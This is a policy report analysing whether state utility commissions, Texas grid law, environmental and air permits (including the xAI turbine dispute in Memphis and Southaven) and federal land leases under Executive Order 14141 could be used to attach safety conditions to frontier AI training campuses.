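An AI safety group could try to intervene in a case like the one in Ohio. It would have to show that the outcome could affect it or its members, which would be easier if some of them bought power from the utility. The commission could still exclude its testimony as outside the scope of a rate case. The commission's staff or the state's consumer advocate could also raise AI safety, but consumer advocates mostly focus on bills. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Center Costs*, for example, presents the Ohio settlement as protection for households and small businesses from costs that data centers cause.

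The easiest route might be a settlement in which a developer agrees to the condition. PUCO judges a settlement by whether capable parties bargained seriously, whether the package benefits ratepayers and the public interest, and whether it violates an important regulatory principle. A developer that wanted a tariff approved quickly might accept a modest reporting duty, and perhaps nobody else would object. PUCO would still need some authority over the subject to enforce the duty later.

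Organized opponents of data centers already use these proceedings for other purposes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, advises advocates either to petition a commission to open a case or to use a utility's next rate case. It wants commissions to create separate rates for customers above 20 MW, charge those customers the full cost of serving them, and require them to cut their power use in emergencies.

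Neither PUCO's announcement of the Ohio case nor Utility Dive's account of a 2026 Texas case mentions a party that asked for a safety condition. These are only two cases, and this report could easily have missed a request in another state.

In some cases the law bars outside groups from commission proceedings. Under Texas's 2025 statute on large loads, only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies in the deal may take part in a proceeding on connecting a new data center beside an existing power plant. When the Texas Competitive Power Advocates and the gas producer BKV made filings in the 2026 case, the commission's staff argued that they had no standing. The final order did not address their arguments. An AI safety group would presumably meet the same objection.

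### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 on May 29, 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 20, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to write standards for connecting large loads in ERCOT's region. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets the same 75 MW threshold that ERCOT uses and lets the commission lower it if necessary.

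A customer above the threshold must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove site control and make a financial commitment. The main disclosures it must make are any similar request pending elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one, and any backup generators that could cover at least half of its demand. Planners want this information so they can tell which projects are real and what generation they could call on in an emergency.

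The statute also lets customers withhold or anonymize sensitive details about competing requests, and utilities may share what customers disclose only with the commission and ERCOT. Developers guard their training plans closely, so they would probably insist on similar protection for a report on who will train what at a site. The disclosures Texas now requires are much less detailed than such a report would be.

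### Shedding load on command

Senate Bill 6 brings Texas closest to meeting one of the five test conditions, that a campus be able to shed power on a government order. Utilities must be able to curtail customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, and any equipment needed must be in place before the customer connects. The utility may use the equipment during firm load shed, the stage of a grid emergency when the operator cuts off customers who have paid for uninterrupted service. The law exempts certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities.

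ERCOT can also act earlier against large loads that have substantial backup generation:

1. It warns them, before or during an energy emergency, that it may call on them.
2. It uses up nearly all the reserves and other services it can buy in the market.
3. It can then direct the utility to make each customer either start its generators or cut its load.

The commission applied a stricter version in an order of July 23, 2026. Crusoe, which also builds the Abilene campus, was developing a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm of about the same capacity. It was the site's second data center, and the two together would draw about 525 MW, roughly twice what the wind farm could produce. Crusoe and Ensign, which would operate the new building, argued that taking the entire site offline was disproportionate, but the commission disagreed. Utility Dive reports that the data center must be able to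 curtail its full load within 30 minutes, if necessary by opening a breaker that physically disconnects it. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable, and the operator cannot collect payments from demand-reduction programs tied to the arrangement.

The physical means for a government to cut off an AI data center therefore already exists in Texas, and the law requires that it be maintained. But the commission may set conditions on these co-location deals only "as necessary to maintain system reliability," so the breaker does not give any official the authority to stop a training run, and neither does the remote disconnection in FERC's orders.

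Shedding load does not necessarily stop the computing either. ERCOT needs the campus to stop drawing on the grid, which the campus can do by switching to its own generators. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the July order effectively requires developers who co-locate to have full backup, enough to carry the load off-grid for a meaningful time. He called this an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule meant to make data centers easier to disconnect could leave them better able to keep training after being disconnected. A safety condition would have to cover the on-site generators as well.

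These co-location cases also leave little room for delay. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal after it receives the required information, and the commission then has another 60 days to decide. If the commission misses its deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved.

### The 2026 pause

Texas showed in August 2026 that it could withhold grid connections more broadly. In a letter to the commission and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection before any more moved forward. He cited about 474 GW of pending requests, more than five times the state's record peak demand. He also complained that data centers had ignored a state survey of their water and power use. Only 28 of the 377 firms the commission surveyed had responded (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

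ERCOT complied the same day. It delayed Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads, and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. On August 20 the commission approved the deadline changes ERCOT needed, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Neither the legislature nor a court took part in any of these steps.

Reports on the size of the pause varied widely. Many headlines gave a figure of 1,800 projects, which was the number of requests in ERCOT's queue. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centers that could face delays at about 300. The immediate effect was smaller. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) counts 17 projects through the end of the year that had finished every other step and needed only permission to switch on. Their combined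 peak demand was planned to reach 6,608 MW over five years.

The pause did not cover data centers below 75 MW, other kinds of large load, campuses that supply all their own power, or places outside ERCOT's region, such as El Paso. A frontier training campus that relied on the ERCOT grid would nearly always have been large enough for the pause to apply.

Abbott asked about tax breaks, electricity, water, effects on neighbors, and who owns and controls each project, but not about AI models. The question about ownership and control partly overlaps with a condition that developers report who will train what at a site. ERCOT's eligibility check for Batch Zero goes a little further, because some developers must confirm who will use the power, and ERCOT may ask for the contract with that customer. It can also ask for purchase orders and inspect sites. Auditors with these powers could learn which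 company will occupy a campus, but they would have no reason to ask what it plans to train.

The threat of refusal seems to have made developers cooperate. By November 5, ERCOT had answers from 93% of the 465 projects it asked about community impacts, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story published by La Nación. About 7% of firms answered the earlier survey, which went to a different group and asked different questions, but the gap is very large. This is probably the most encouraging part of the episode for safety advocates, because withholding a grid connection would be an effective way to enforce any future law requiring developers to report planned training.

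The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality resumed issuing permits to data centers in mid-November, after Abbott had told it in September to stop. The separate grid pause appears to have continued, although many news reports in November announced that the freeze was over. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT or the utility commission had lifted it. ERCOT was due to file its findings on December 10, and the commissioners planned to discuss them a week later.

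Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The commission's staff has also drafted a standard contract between large loads and their utilities. It would require each customer to pay the full cost of its connection facilities, disclose its water and energy use, and submit to audits by ERCOT and the commission's staff. The staff asked for comments on whether customers should be able to transfer the contract to another company. A ban on transfers would help regulators keep track of who holds each connection, which matters because the company that builds a campus may not be the one that trains models in it.

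### Rates and reliability, or the public interest

A commission's power to add a safety condition to a contract like this depends partly on how its legislature described its job. In Senate Bill 6, Texas lawmakers told the commission to support business development while "minimizing the potential for stranded infrastructure costs and maintaining system reliability." None of these purposes covers the danger a model might pose to the public. PUCO describes its role in Ohio similarly, as ensuring "adequate, safe and reliable utility services at fair prices," where "safe" refers to the utility's service.

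California's mandate is broader. Section 701 of its Public Utilities Code lets the state commission "do all things" that are "necessary and convenient" to supervise utilities, including things the code doesn't list. Section 451 requires utilities to provide the service and equipment needed to promote the "safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of customers, employees and the public. An advocate could argue that a utility breaches this duty if it supplies a gigawatt of power to a developer that leaves a dangerous model open to theft.

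California's courts have limited the power, however. In *Consumers Lobby Against Monopolies v. Public Utilities Commission* (1979), the state's supreme court held that any additional powers the commission uses under section 701 must be "cognate and germane" to utility regulation. As under federal reliability law, a rule protecting a campus's power controls would probably qualify, but a rule protecting model weights would be hard to describe as utility regulation. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*, a case about utilities' hiring, the US Supreme Court similarly held that the words "public interest" are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare." State courts don't have to follow that reading when they interpret their own statutes, but a developer would cite it.

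A state legislature has more freedom than its commission. The duty to serve and the ban on undue discrimination in retail service come largely from state law, so lawmakers can write exceptions to them, within constitutional and federal limits. Texas lawmakers have already required equipment that can cut off a large customer and listed the emergencies in which the utility may use it. They could add another kind of emergency.

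Texas's Senate Bill 6 bars the state commission from limiting the authority of city-owned utilities and electric cooperatives to impose extra "electric service requirements" on large loads. Austin's city council governs Austin Energy, so the officials who decide on a data center's zoning could also set terms for its power. To require AI model testing this way, they would have to persuade a court that testing is a requirement of electric service.

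## What can environmental review and air permits require?

Environmental agencies seem better placed than state utility commissions to impose an AI safety condition, because the commissions may regulate only electric service, while environmental statutes protect the public from harm that private projects cause. Review statutes, including NEPA and state laws such as New York's and California's, require an agency to study a project's effects before approving it. These reviews can cover a wide range of effects without obliging the developer to do anything. Permit statutes, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, set limits that a developer must obey, but only on narrow subjects.

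### When does a private campus need federal review?

NEPA applies to a private campus only when the developer needs a federal agency's approval, money or land. In 2023, Congress narrowed the law's reach by excluding projects with minimal federal funding, and projects with minimal federal involvement whose outcome the agency cannot control.

A campus on private land is most likely to trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) by needing a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands. A power line across federal land could also trigger it. An air permit does not, even when the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues it, because Congress provided in 1974 that no action under the Clean Air Act counts as a major federal action. A developer that keeps its buildings out of wetlands can therefore install a gigawatt of gas turbines without NEPA review.

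Where NEPA applies, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects, and a shorter environmental assessment if it is unsure. It writes neither if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions the agency has already found to have no significant effect in normal circumstances.

### Could a court make an agency study a model's risks?

Suppose a developer needs an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill ten acres of wetland for a frontier training campus. A safety group sues, arguing that the impact statement must consider what would happen if someone stole the weights of a model trained there, or used the model to design a pathogen. Three Supreme Court decisions would make the group's case hard to win.

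In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort the Forest Service had approved in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that NEPA prescribes a process, not a result. An agency that has properly studied a harm may accept it without adopting a plan to reduce it. The Court also held that agencies no longer had to analyze the worst case, which is a serious problem for arguments about AI catastrophe. The rule that replaced worst-case analysis still required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible science supported them, but the White House council that wrote the rule withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025.

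*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned safety rules for Mexican trucks, which the President had decided to let onto US roads. The agency that wrote the rules did not study the trucks' exhaust. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it didn't have to, because an agency need not study an effect it cannot lawfully prevent, and this one had no power to keep out trucks that met its rules.

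*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway board for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that judges must give an agency substantial deference on the scope of its environmental review and that the agency need not consider the effects of separate projects such as oil wells and refineries.

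The safety group's best reply would start from the Corps' own regulations, which require it to weigh how a proposed activity "and its intended use" would affect the public interest, and which list safety as a factor. The campus is intended for training models, and the training would happen on the site itself, whereas Utah's oil would be refined elsewhere. The Corps can also refuse a permit that is contrary to the public interest, so it arguably has the power over the outcome that the truck agency lacked.

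In *Mall Properties v. Marsh* (1987), a federal trial court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had exceeded its authority by refusing to let a developer fill wetlands for a shopping mall in North Haven, Connecticut. The Corps had objected that the mall would draw business away from New Haven, but the court found that this loss did not follow from a change in the physical environment. The Supreme Court had taken the same approach in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), where residents near Three Mile Island wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of living with the risk of another accident. The National Environmental Policy Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a physical change. The risk that an AI model will help someone engineer a pathogen is probably too remote from the filling of a wetland for a data center, because developers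 would first have to finish the model, a thief or reckless customer would have to misuse it, and a laboratory elsewhere would have to make the pathogen.

Courts have disagreed about whether environmental reviews must consider sabotage, which is closer to the theft of model weights. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the commission could not simply refuse to consider a terrorist attack on a store of used nuclear fuel. Another appeals court disagreed in 2009. But an attack on nuclear fuel would spread radiation around the site, and Congress gave the commission the job of keeping nuclear material safe, whereas the Corps has no comparable job for AI.

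After *Seven County*, a court would almost certainly let the Corps leave the models out of its review. The same deference might protect the Corps if it added a chapter on model security. That chapter could be useful, because the developer would face questions about its security in a public process. Under *Robertson*, though, the Corps could publish an alarming chapter and still grant the permit. To require better security, it would need authority from another statute.

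### State review laws

New York's and California's laws cover private projects more often, because they apply when a state or local agency has discretion over an approval, such as a rezoning. They also require more than a study. California agencies must avoid or reduce significant harm where feasible, unless they find that other benefits outweigh it. New York agencies must minimize harm as far as practicable, and may impose conditions to do so.

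Both laws still concern a project's surroundings. California's statute defines the environment as the physical conditions in the affected area, and agencies enforcing it may use only the powers that other laws give them. New York's definition adds "existing community or neighborhood character," but its regulations require conditions to be reasonably related to the impacts identified in the environmental study. A New York town could require quieter cooling fans, but it would struggle to treat the theft of an AI model as a change in neighborhood character. New York's 2026 pause on state environmental permits was a different kind of measure, closer to a moratorium.

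### Faster reviews for data centers

While advocates looked for ways to make these reviews do more, the federal government was shortening them. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of load for AI work, and its definition specifically includes training. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order has several parts:

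- Agencies had to list their existing categorical exclusions that could help such projects, and work with the White House on new ones.
- Agencies are to presume that a project needs no NEPA review on account of federal aid if the aid covers less than half its cost.
- Projects can enter FAST-41, a program from a 2015 law that publishes a timetable for federal reviews and tracks whether agencies keep to it.
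- The EPA and the Army were to look for ways to speed up air and water permits.

In 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers listed data centers among the developments that may use a nationwide permit to fill up to half an acre of wetland. The Corps has already completed the NEPA review for that permit, so a campus that uses it has no impact statement for anyone to challenge. The EPA said in September 2025 that it planned to let developers build the non-emitting parts of a project before getting an air permit. A developer could then put up its data halls while the permitting agency was still reviewing its turbines, so a refusal would come after the developer had spent more money.

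Federal permitting policy treats AI training as a separate category, but only to speed up approvals. The order sets no requirements for the models in return.

### What an air permit can contain

State or local agencies issue air permits under plans that the EPA approves. A plan must be at least as strict as the federal rules, and once approved it is enforceable in federal court. How much review a project gets depends mainly on its potential to emit, which is usually the pollution it could release if it ran all year at full capacity.

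A new source generally counts as major, and needs the strictest construction permit, if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The threshold is 100 tons for some types of plant, and it can be lower still where the air already fails federal standards. A separate operating permit is required at 100 tons a year of an ordinary pollutant or 10 tons of a single hazardous one. A project below the construction threshold gets a minor permit, like the ones that let building start at Abilene.

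For a major source, the agency models how the plant would affect the surrounding air, takes public comment and sets limits. The permit typically covers:

1. **Emissions:** tons per year and pounds per hour of each pollutant.
2. **Control technology:** the best available controls, which the agency chooses after weighing cost and energy use. For turbines these often include a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.
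3. **Operation:** which fuel the equipment may burn, and for how many hours.
4. **Monitoring:** instruments in the stack, fuel records and regular reports.

An emission limit can also restrict how much a developer computes, but the developer can comply by cleaning the exhaust and still train the model it had planned. The turbines in the lawsuit against xAI could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 495 MW, according to the plaintiffs. At that rate, a plant would reach the 250-ton threshold at about 73 MW. With catalysts that remove 90% of the nitrogen oxides, the full 495 MW would emit about 170 tons.

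The Clean Air Act gives agencies little basis for using air permits to regulate AI models. Before issuing a major construction permit, the agency must hear public comment on the plant's air quality impact, alternatives to it and "other appropriate considerations." In areas with bad air, the developer must show that the benefits of a new source significantly outweigh its "environmental and social costs." An advocate could not easily count a dangerous model among those costs, because the statute includes only costs that result from the location, construction or modification of the source, which is a set of turbines. The Act's general clause on operating permits lets an agency add other conditions only where they are necessary to assure compliance with the Act. A requirement to admit model evaluators would not qualify, because it would not affect air quality.

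### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The fullest test of air law against a frontier developer began in South Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI opened its first Colossus data center there in an old appliance factory, and supplied much of its power from gas turbines on trailers. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and made it part of an arm called SpaceXAI.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, says xAI ran as many as 35 turbines without permits from June 2024, and that they could emit more than 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. SELC put the turbines' total capacity at about 420 MW. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, at first accepted that turbines on site for less than 364 days needed no permit.

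In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit covering 15 turbines. In June, SELC gave notice on behalf of the NAACP that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice before such a suit, which gives a polluter time to comply. On July 2 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW, and xAI removed its other turbines. SELC credits its notice for the removal. But a new substation had also begun to supply 150 MW from the grid that spring, so xAI may have had less need for the extra turbines.

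The Memphis data center thus ran for about a year on turbines without a permit, and the case never reached a court.

### The second plant, in Mississippi

For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and most of the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule.

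In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the Southaven turbines would be exempt from permits. It considered them mobile because each would stay on its trailer, and temporary because each would remain for less than a year. The plaintiffs describe the turbines as weighing more than 200,000 pounds each and measuring 14 feet tall and 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. DeSoto County News quoted an SELC attorney as saying, "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits." In January 2026 the EPA also took the position that such turbines need permits.

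The company said it was running 27 turbines without permits in January 2026. In July, CNA's *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported that Reuters had found 57 at Southaven and two at another site. State regulators counted 69 that month, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, Gaffney reports. Either the number of turbines more than doubled in half a year, or it was already higher in January than the company acknowledged.

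| Site and date | Turbines | Capacity | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, from June 2024 | Up to 35 | About 420 MW | No permit; the county treated them as temporary |
| Memphis, July 2025 | 15 | 247 MW | County permit |
| Southaven, April 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | No permit; state exemption |
| Southaven, July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | No permit; state exemption |
| Southaven, permanent plant | 41 | About 1,200 MW | State permit of March 2026 |

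The state did require a permit for the permanent plant, and issued it on March 10, 2026, three weeks after the only public hearing. The NAACP (2026) objected that officials had scheduled the proceedings for an election day, almost three hours from the people affected. The state's permit board reconsidered and upheld the decision at an evidentiary hearing on November 9 and 10, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

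In late July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The deadline is July 2027 (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*). If any of the first turbines stay until then, they will have been there for nearly two years under an exemption meant for stays of less than a year.

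Water law caused SpaceXAI more trouble. Inspectors confirmed on July 16, 2026 that the company had begun building at two Southaven properties without stormwater permits, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. One is the site of a planned $20 billion data center. Mississippi said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. The company warned investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, which is about 0.03% of the data center's planned cost.

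### The lawsuit over Southaven

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech, the subsidiary that runs the plant, in federal court. They sued under the Clean Air Act's citizen suit provision, which lets private parties enforce the law against a polluter. The complaint covers the 27 turbines the plaintiffs knew of. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available controls and impose penalties, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and SELC represent the NAACP. On May 6 the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down during the case.

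On June 15, the Justice Department asked in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. The government argued that the Constitution leaves enforcement decisions to the executive branch, so it could end a citizen suit it opposed. No court had adopted that argument, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The Act bars a citizen suit only when the government has begun its own case and is pursuing it diligently, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*.

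To show the stakes, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. The government also said the US military had used a version of Grok in its operations in Iran, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not end it, and wrote that she did not consider its national security concerns relevant. On October 30 she refused xAI's request to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources, partly because nothing propels them while they run, and that citizen suits are constitutional. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its exemption, but that the court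 did not have to follow the state's reading. The finding of fair notice may still help xAI argue for lower penalties.

When she issued that opinion, the judge had not decided whether xAI was liable or ruled on the preliminary injunction. Mississippi's regulator responded that it was not a party and that the order did not bind it. On November 30 the government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the suit (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). An appeal could settle whether other data centers may run on trailer-mounted turbines without permits, and whether neighbors can sue when the federal government objects.

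Judge Brown's remark about national security also matters for safety advocates. If Grok's military value is irrelevant to whether a turbine needs a permit, so are its dangers. The model's uses could matter more when she rules on the injunction, because courts then weigh the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court let the Navy keep training with sonar that might harm whales, largely because of the military's needs. A plaintiff could try to argue that a model's dangers weigh in favor of an injunction. Even a judge who agreed would be deciding only whether the turbines could run, and the developer could resume training on power from a permitted source.

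### How much delay, and what it could buy

Colossus 2 appears to have lost little or no computing time to the permit dispute by the end of November 2026. Neither the state nor the judge had ordered the turbines off. If Mississippi had required a permit before installation, the delay could have been substantial, given how fast frontier developers were moving in 2025 and 2026. The company began installing turbines at Southaven in August 2025, seven months before the state issued its first air permit for the site, and would still have had to build the plant after getting the permit.

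A regulator can cause delay much more directly by withholding permits, as Texas did in the fall of 2026 when it halted air permits for data centers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, probably received the first permit after the halt, for a $24 billion computing project near the Mexican border, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*.

Penalties are a weaker threat. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the whole plant as one violation, a year of penalties would total at most about $45 million. Gaffney cites Cleanview's estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so 495 MW might bring in $5 billion or more a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would rise to about $1.2 billion a year, which a developer would have to take seriously.

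Opponents of a campus have won local concessions through these fights. The company has promised to remove the 69 temporary turbines, and it built a $7 million sound wall at Southaven, though Gaffney found that the wall did little to quiet the plant. Communities have been able to bargain over noise, equipment and emissions because statutes or local rules cover them.

Regulators would need much broader authority to impose a condition on AI. The Mississippi agency that issues the air permit has no authority over computers in Tennessee, the county agency in Memphis has no authority over turbines in Mississippi, and neither regulates what xAI trains. As in a utility case, a settlement is the most plausible way around that limit. Plaintiffs suing over air pollution could ask xAI to publish safety tests for Grok as one condition of dropping their case. They would probably have to give up something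 on air quality in return, and the NAACP's members in Southaven have little reason to do that.

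## What conditions can the federal government put in a lease of its own land?

A permit agency can demand only what its statute covers, but a landlord has more freedom because it is making a contract about its own property and the other side can decline the deal. Private landlords limit subletting, require insurance and reserve the right to inspect without needing a law that imposes those duties on every building. The federal government is in a similar position when it leases land to a data center developer, so a lease term about AI models doesn't have to reduce air pollution or keep the grid stable.

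Federal agencies have less freedom than private owners to set lease terms. The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress power over federal land, and in *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976) the Supreme Court described that power as "without limitations." An agency has only the part of that power that Congress has delegated to it, so each lease needs authority from a leasing statute, and some of these statutes allow much more than others. An agency also can't make a tenant give up constitutional rights in return for a site.

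### The leasing statutes

Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the secretary of a military department may lease land on terms that the secretary considers will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Under this very broad standard, a secretary could reasonably decide that the country is safer if nobody can steal the weights of a model trained on an Air Force base, and a court would probably defer. The Supreme Court read "public interest" narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*, but that case concerned statutes regulating utilities, which could not decline regulation as a developer can decline a lease. A developer could still argue that section 2667 is about managing property, and that a term on model testing is too far removed from that purpose.

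The statute also sets limits on the deal itself:

- The department must control the land and have no current need for it.
- A lease may run longer than five years only if the secretary finds that the longer term would promote the national defense or the public interest.
- The government keeps a right to revoke the lease at any time, unless the secretary makes a similar finding for leaving that right out.
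- The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind.

No lender would finance a multibillion-dollar campus on a five-year lease that the Air Force could cancel at will. A secretary who wants a campus built will probably make both findings, allowing a longer lease and giving up the right to cancel at will, which is the government's strongest remedy if the tenant breaks a safety term. The rule on fair market value also means that the military can't simply lower the rent in exchange for better security, although an appraiser might assign a lower market value to a lease with burdensome terms.

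The Energy Department leases its land mainly under section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's briefing *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that this power covers land the government originally acquired for the Act's purposes. The department must first consider the land's environmental condition, the interests of nearby communities and tribes, and whether its own missions need the land. At sites it is closing or reconfiguring, such as the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, it can also use the Hall Amendment of 1993. That law allows terms that promote national security or the public interest, but limits the initial lease to ten years and requires a special finding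 for longer renewals.

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, has a weaker basis for imposing AI conditions. It grants rights-of-way across public land for power lines and power plants under a 1976 statute. The terms of a right-of-way may protect the public interest only in the land it crosses and the land next to it. BLM could require a developer to restore desert habitat around a solar farm, but a requirement to guard model weights in a data center that the solar farm supplies would be much harder to justify under the statute.

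### Executive Order 14141

The clearest US precedent for safety conditions tied to a site is Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Biden directed the Defense and Energy Secretaries each to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, and to hold competitions for the right to build AI data centers there. Construction was to start by January 2026, with the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The Bureau of Land Management was to find land for clean power plants to supply them.

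The order applied to a "frontier AI data center," meaning one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in either performance or the computing used to make it. FERC's 50 MW threshold covers any large customer, whereas this definition depends on what a site can train and changes as the technology improves. It would be awkward in a general regulation, because an official would have to decide each year which campuses still met it. A land competition mostly avoids this problem, because the bidders are offering to build a frontier site.

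Applicants had to describe the frontier training they proposed to do and the security measures they would take. Section 4(h) then listed ten kinds of terms for the leases, and four of them concerned the AI work:

- **Security, (iv):** The tenant would follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These would protect everything developed, used or stored at the site, expressly including model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards from those already available.
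- **Evaluation, (v):** Companies that owned or operated the data centers would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. It would provide for joint research and evaluations of models developed, run or stored at the site, to assess national security and other significant risks.
- **Investors, (vi):** Tenants would report who was financing the data center and the models running in it. They would also have to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretaries considered a security concern.
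- **Government use, (vii):** Tenants would join in recurring assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where procurement law allowed, they would also commit to giving the government access to the models on terms no worse than the market's.

A separate clause required the Defense Department to write regulations within a year to protect the computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department had to impose the same requirements as far as the law allowed.

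These terms cover three of the five test conditions at least in part.

| Test condition | Closest term in the order | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report who will train what | A plan of proposed training in the application; reports on investors | An express duty to update the plan for later models or tenants |
| Meet a security standard for model weights | Security standards chosen by NIST | A stated level of protection, since NIST had yet to choose |
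| Admit independent evaluators | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute; recurring security assessments | Evaluators from outside government; any consequence for a bad result |
| Shed power on a government order | None | The whole condition |
| Obtain approval before very large training runs | None | The whole condition |

The evaluation term was weaker than it looks, because a memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions and is often unenforceable. A tenant that signed one and then gave the institute late or limited access to its models might not have broken its lease.

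The terms could also have failed to bind the company doing the training. They applied to "non-Federal parties," defined as the companies that contracted with the two departments, and the order let one company own a data center while another operated it. If the Abilene campus had been on an Army base, the Army's tenant might have been Crusoe, with Oracle renting from Crusoe and OpenAI buying computing from Oracle. The Army could have held Crusoe responsible for the security of OpenAI's weights, because the security term covered property stored at the site. But OpenAI would have had no duty to the Army, and Crusoe would have needed to get OpenAI's cooperation through a chain of private contracts. A better lease would require every company that trains a model at the site to sign the evaluation agreement itself.

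The Secretaries had to impose the terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defense, national security or the public interest. Each department also had to determine, site by site, whether it had the legal power to lease the land for this purpose. Such qualifiers are standard in executive orders, because a president can direct how an agency uses its powers but can't add to them. If section 2667 did not support an evaluation term, the order could not have authorized one. Under this wording, a Secretary who thought that strict terms would drive away the best bidder could also have dropped them by deciding that they did not serve national defense.

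Nobody tested any of this. The Energy Department issued its first solicitation in September 2025, by which time President Trump had revoked the order.

### What developers would get in return

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the best argument for why a developer might accept such terms. In early 2025 it proposed Special Compute Zones, regions where the government would help companies quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW in exchange for security commitments.

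The proposal addresses a market failure. AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on defending its model weights against state-backed hackers risks falling behind those that don't. If a foreign government steals the model, much of the damage falls on the public. The institute wants the government to offer companies enough in return for strong security to make it commercially worthwhile, and argues that faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the government has to offer.

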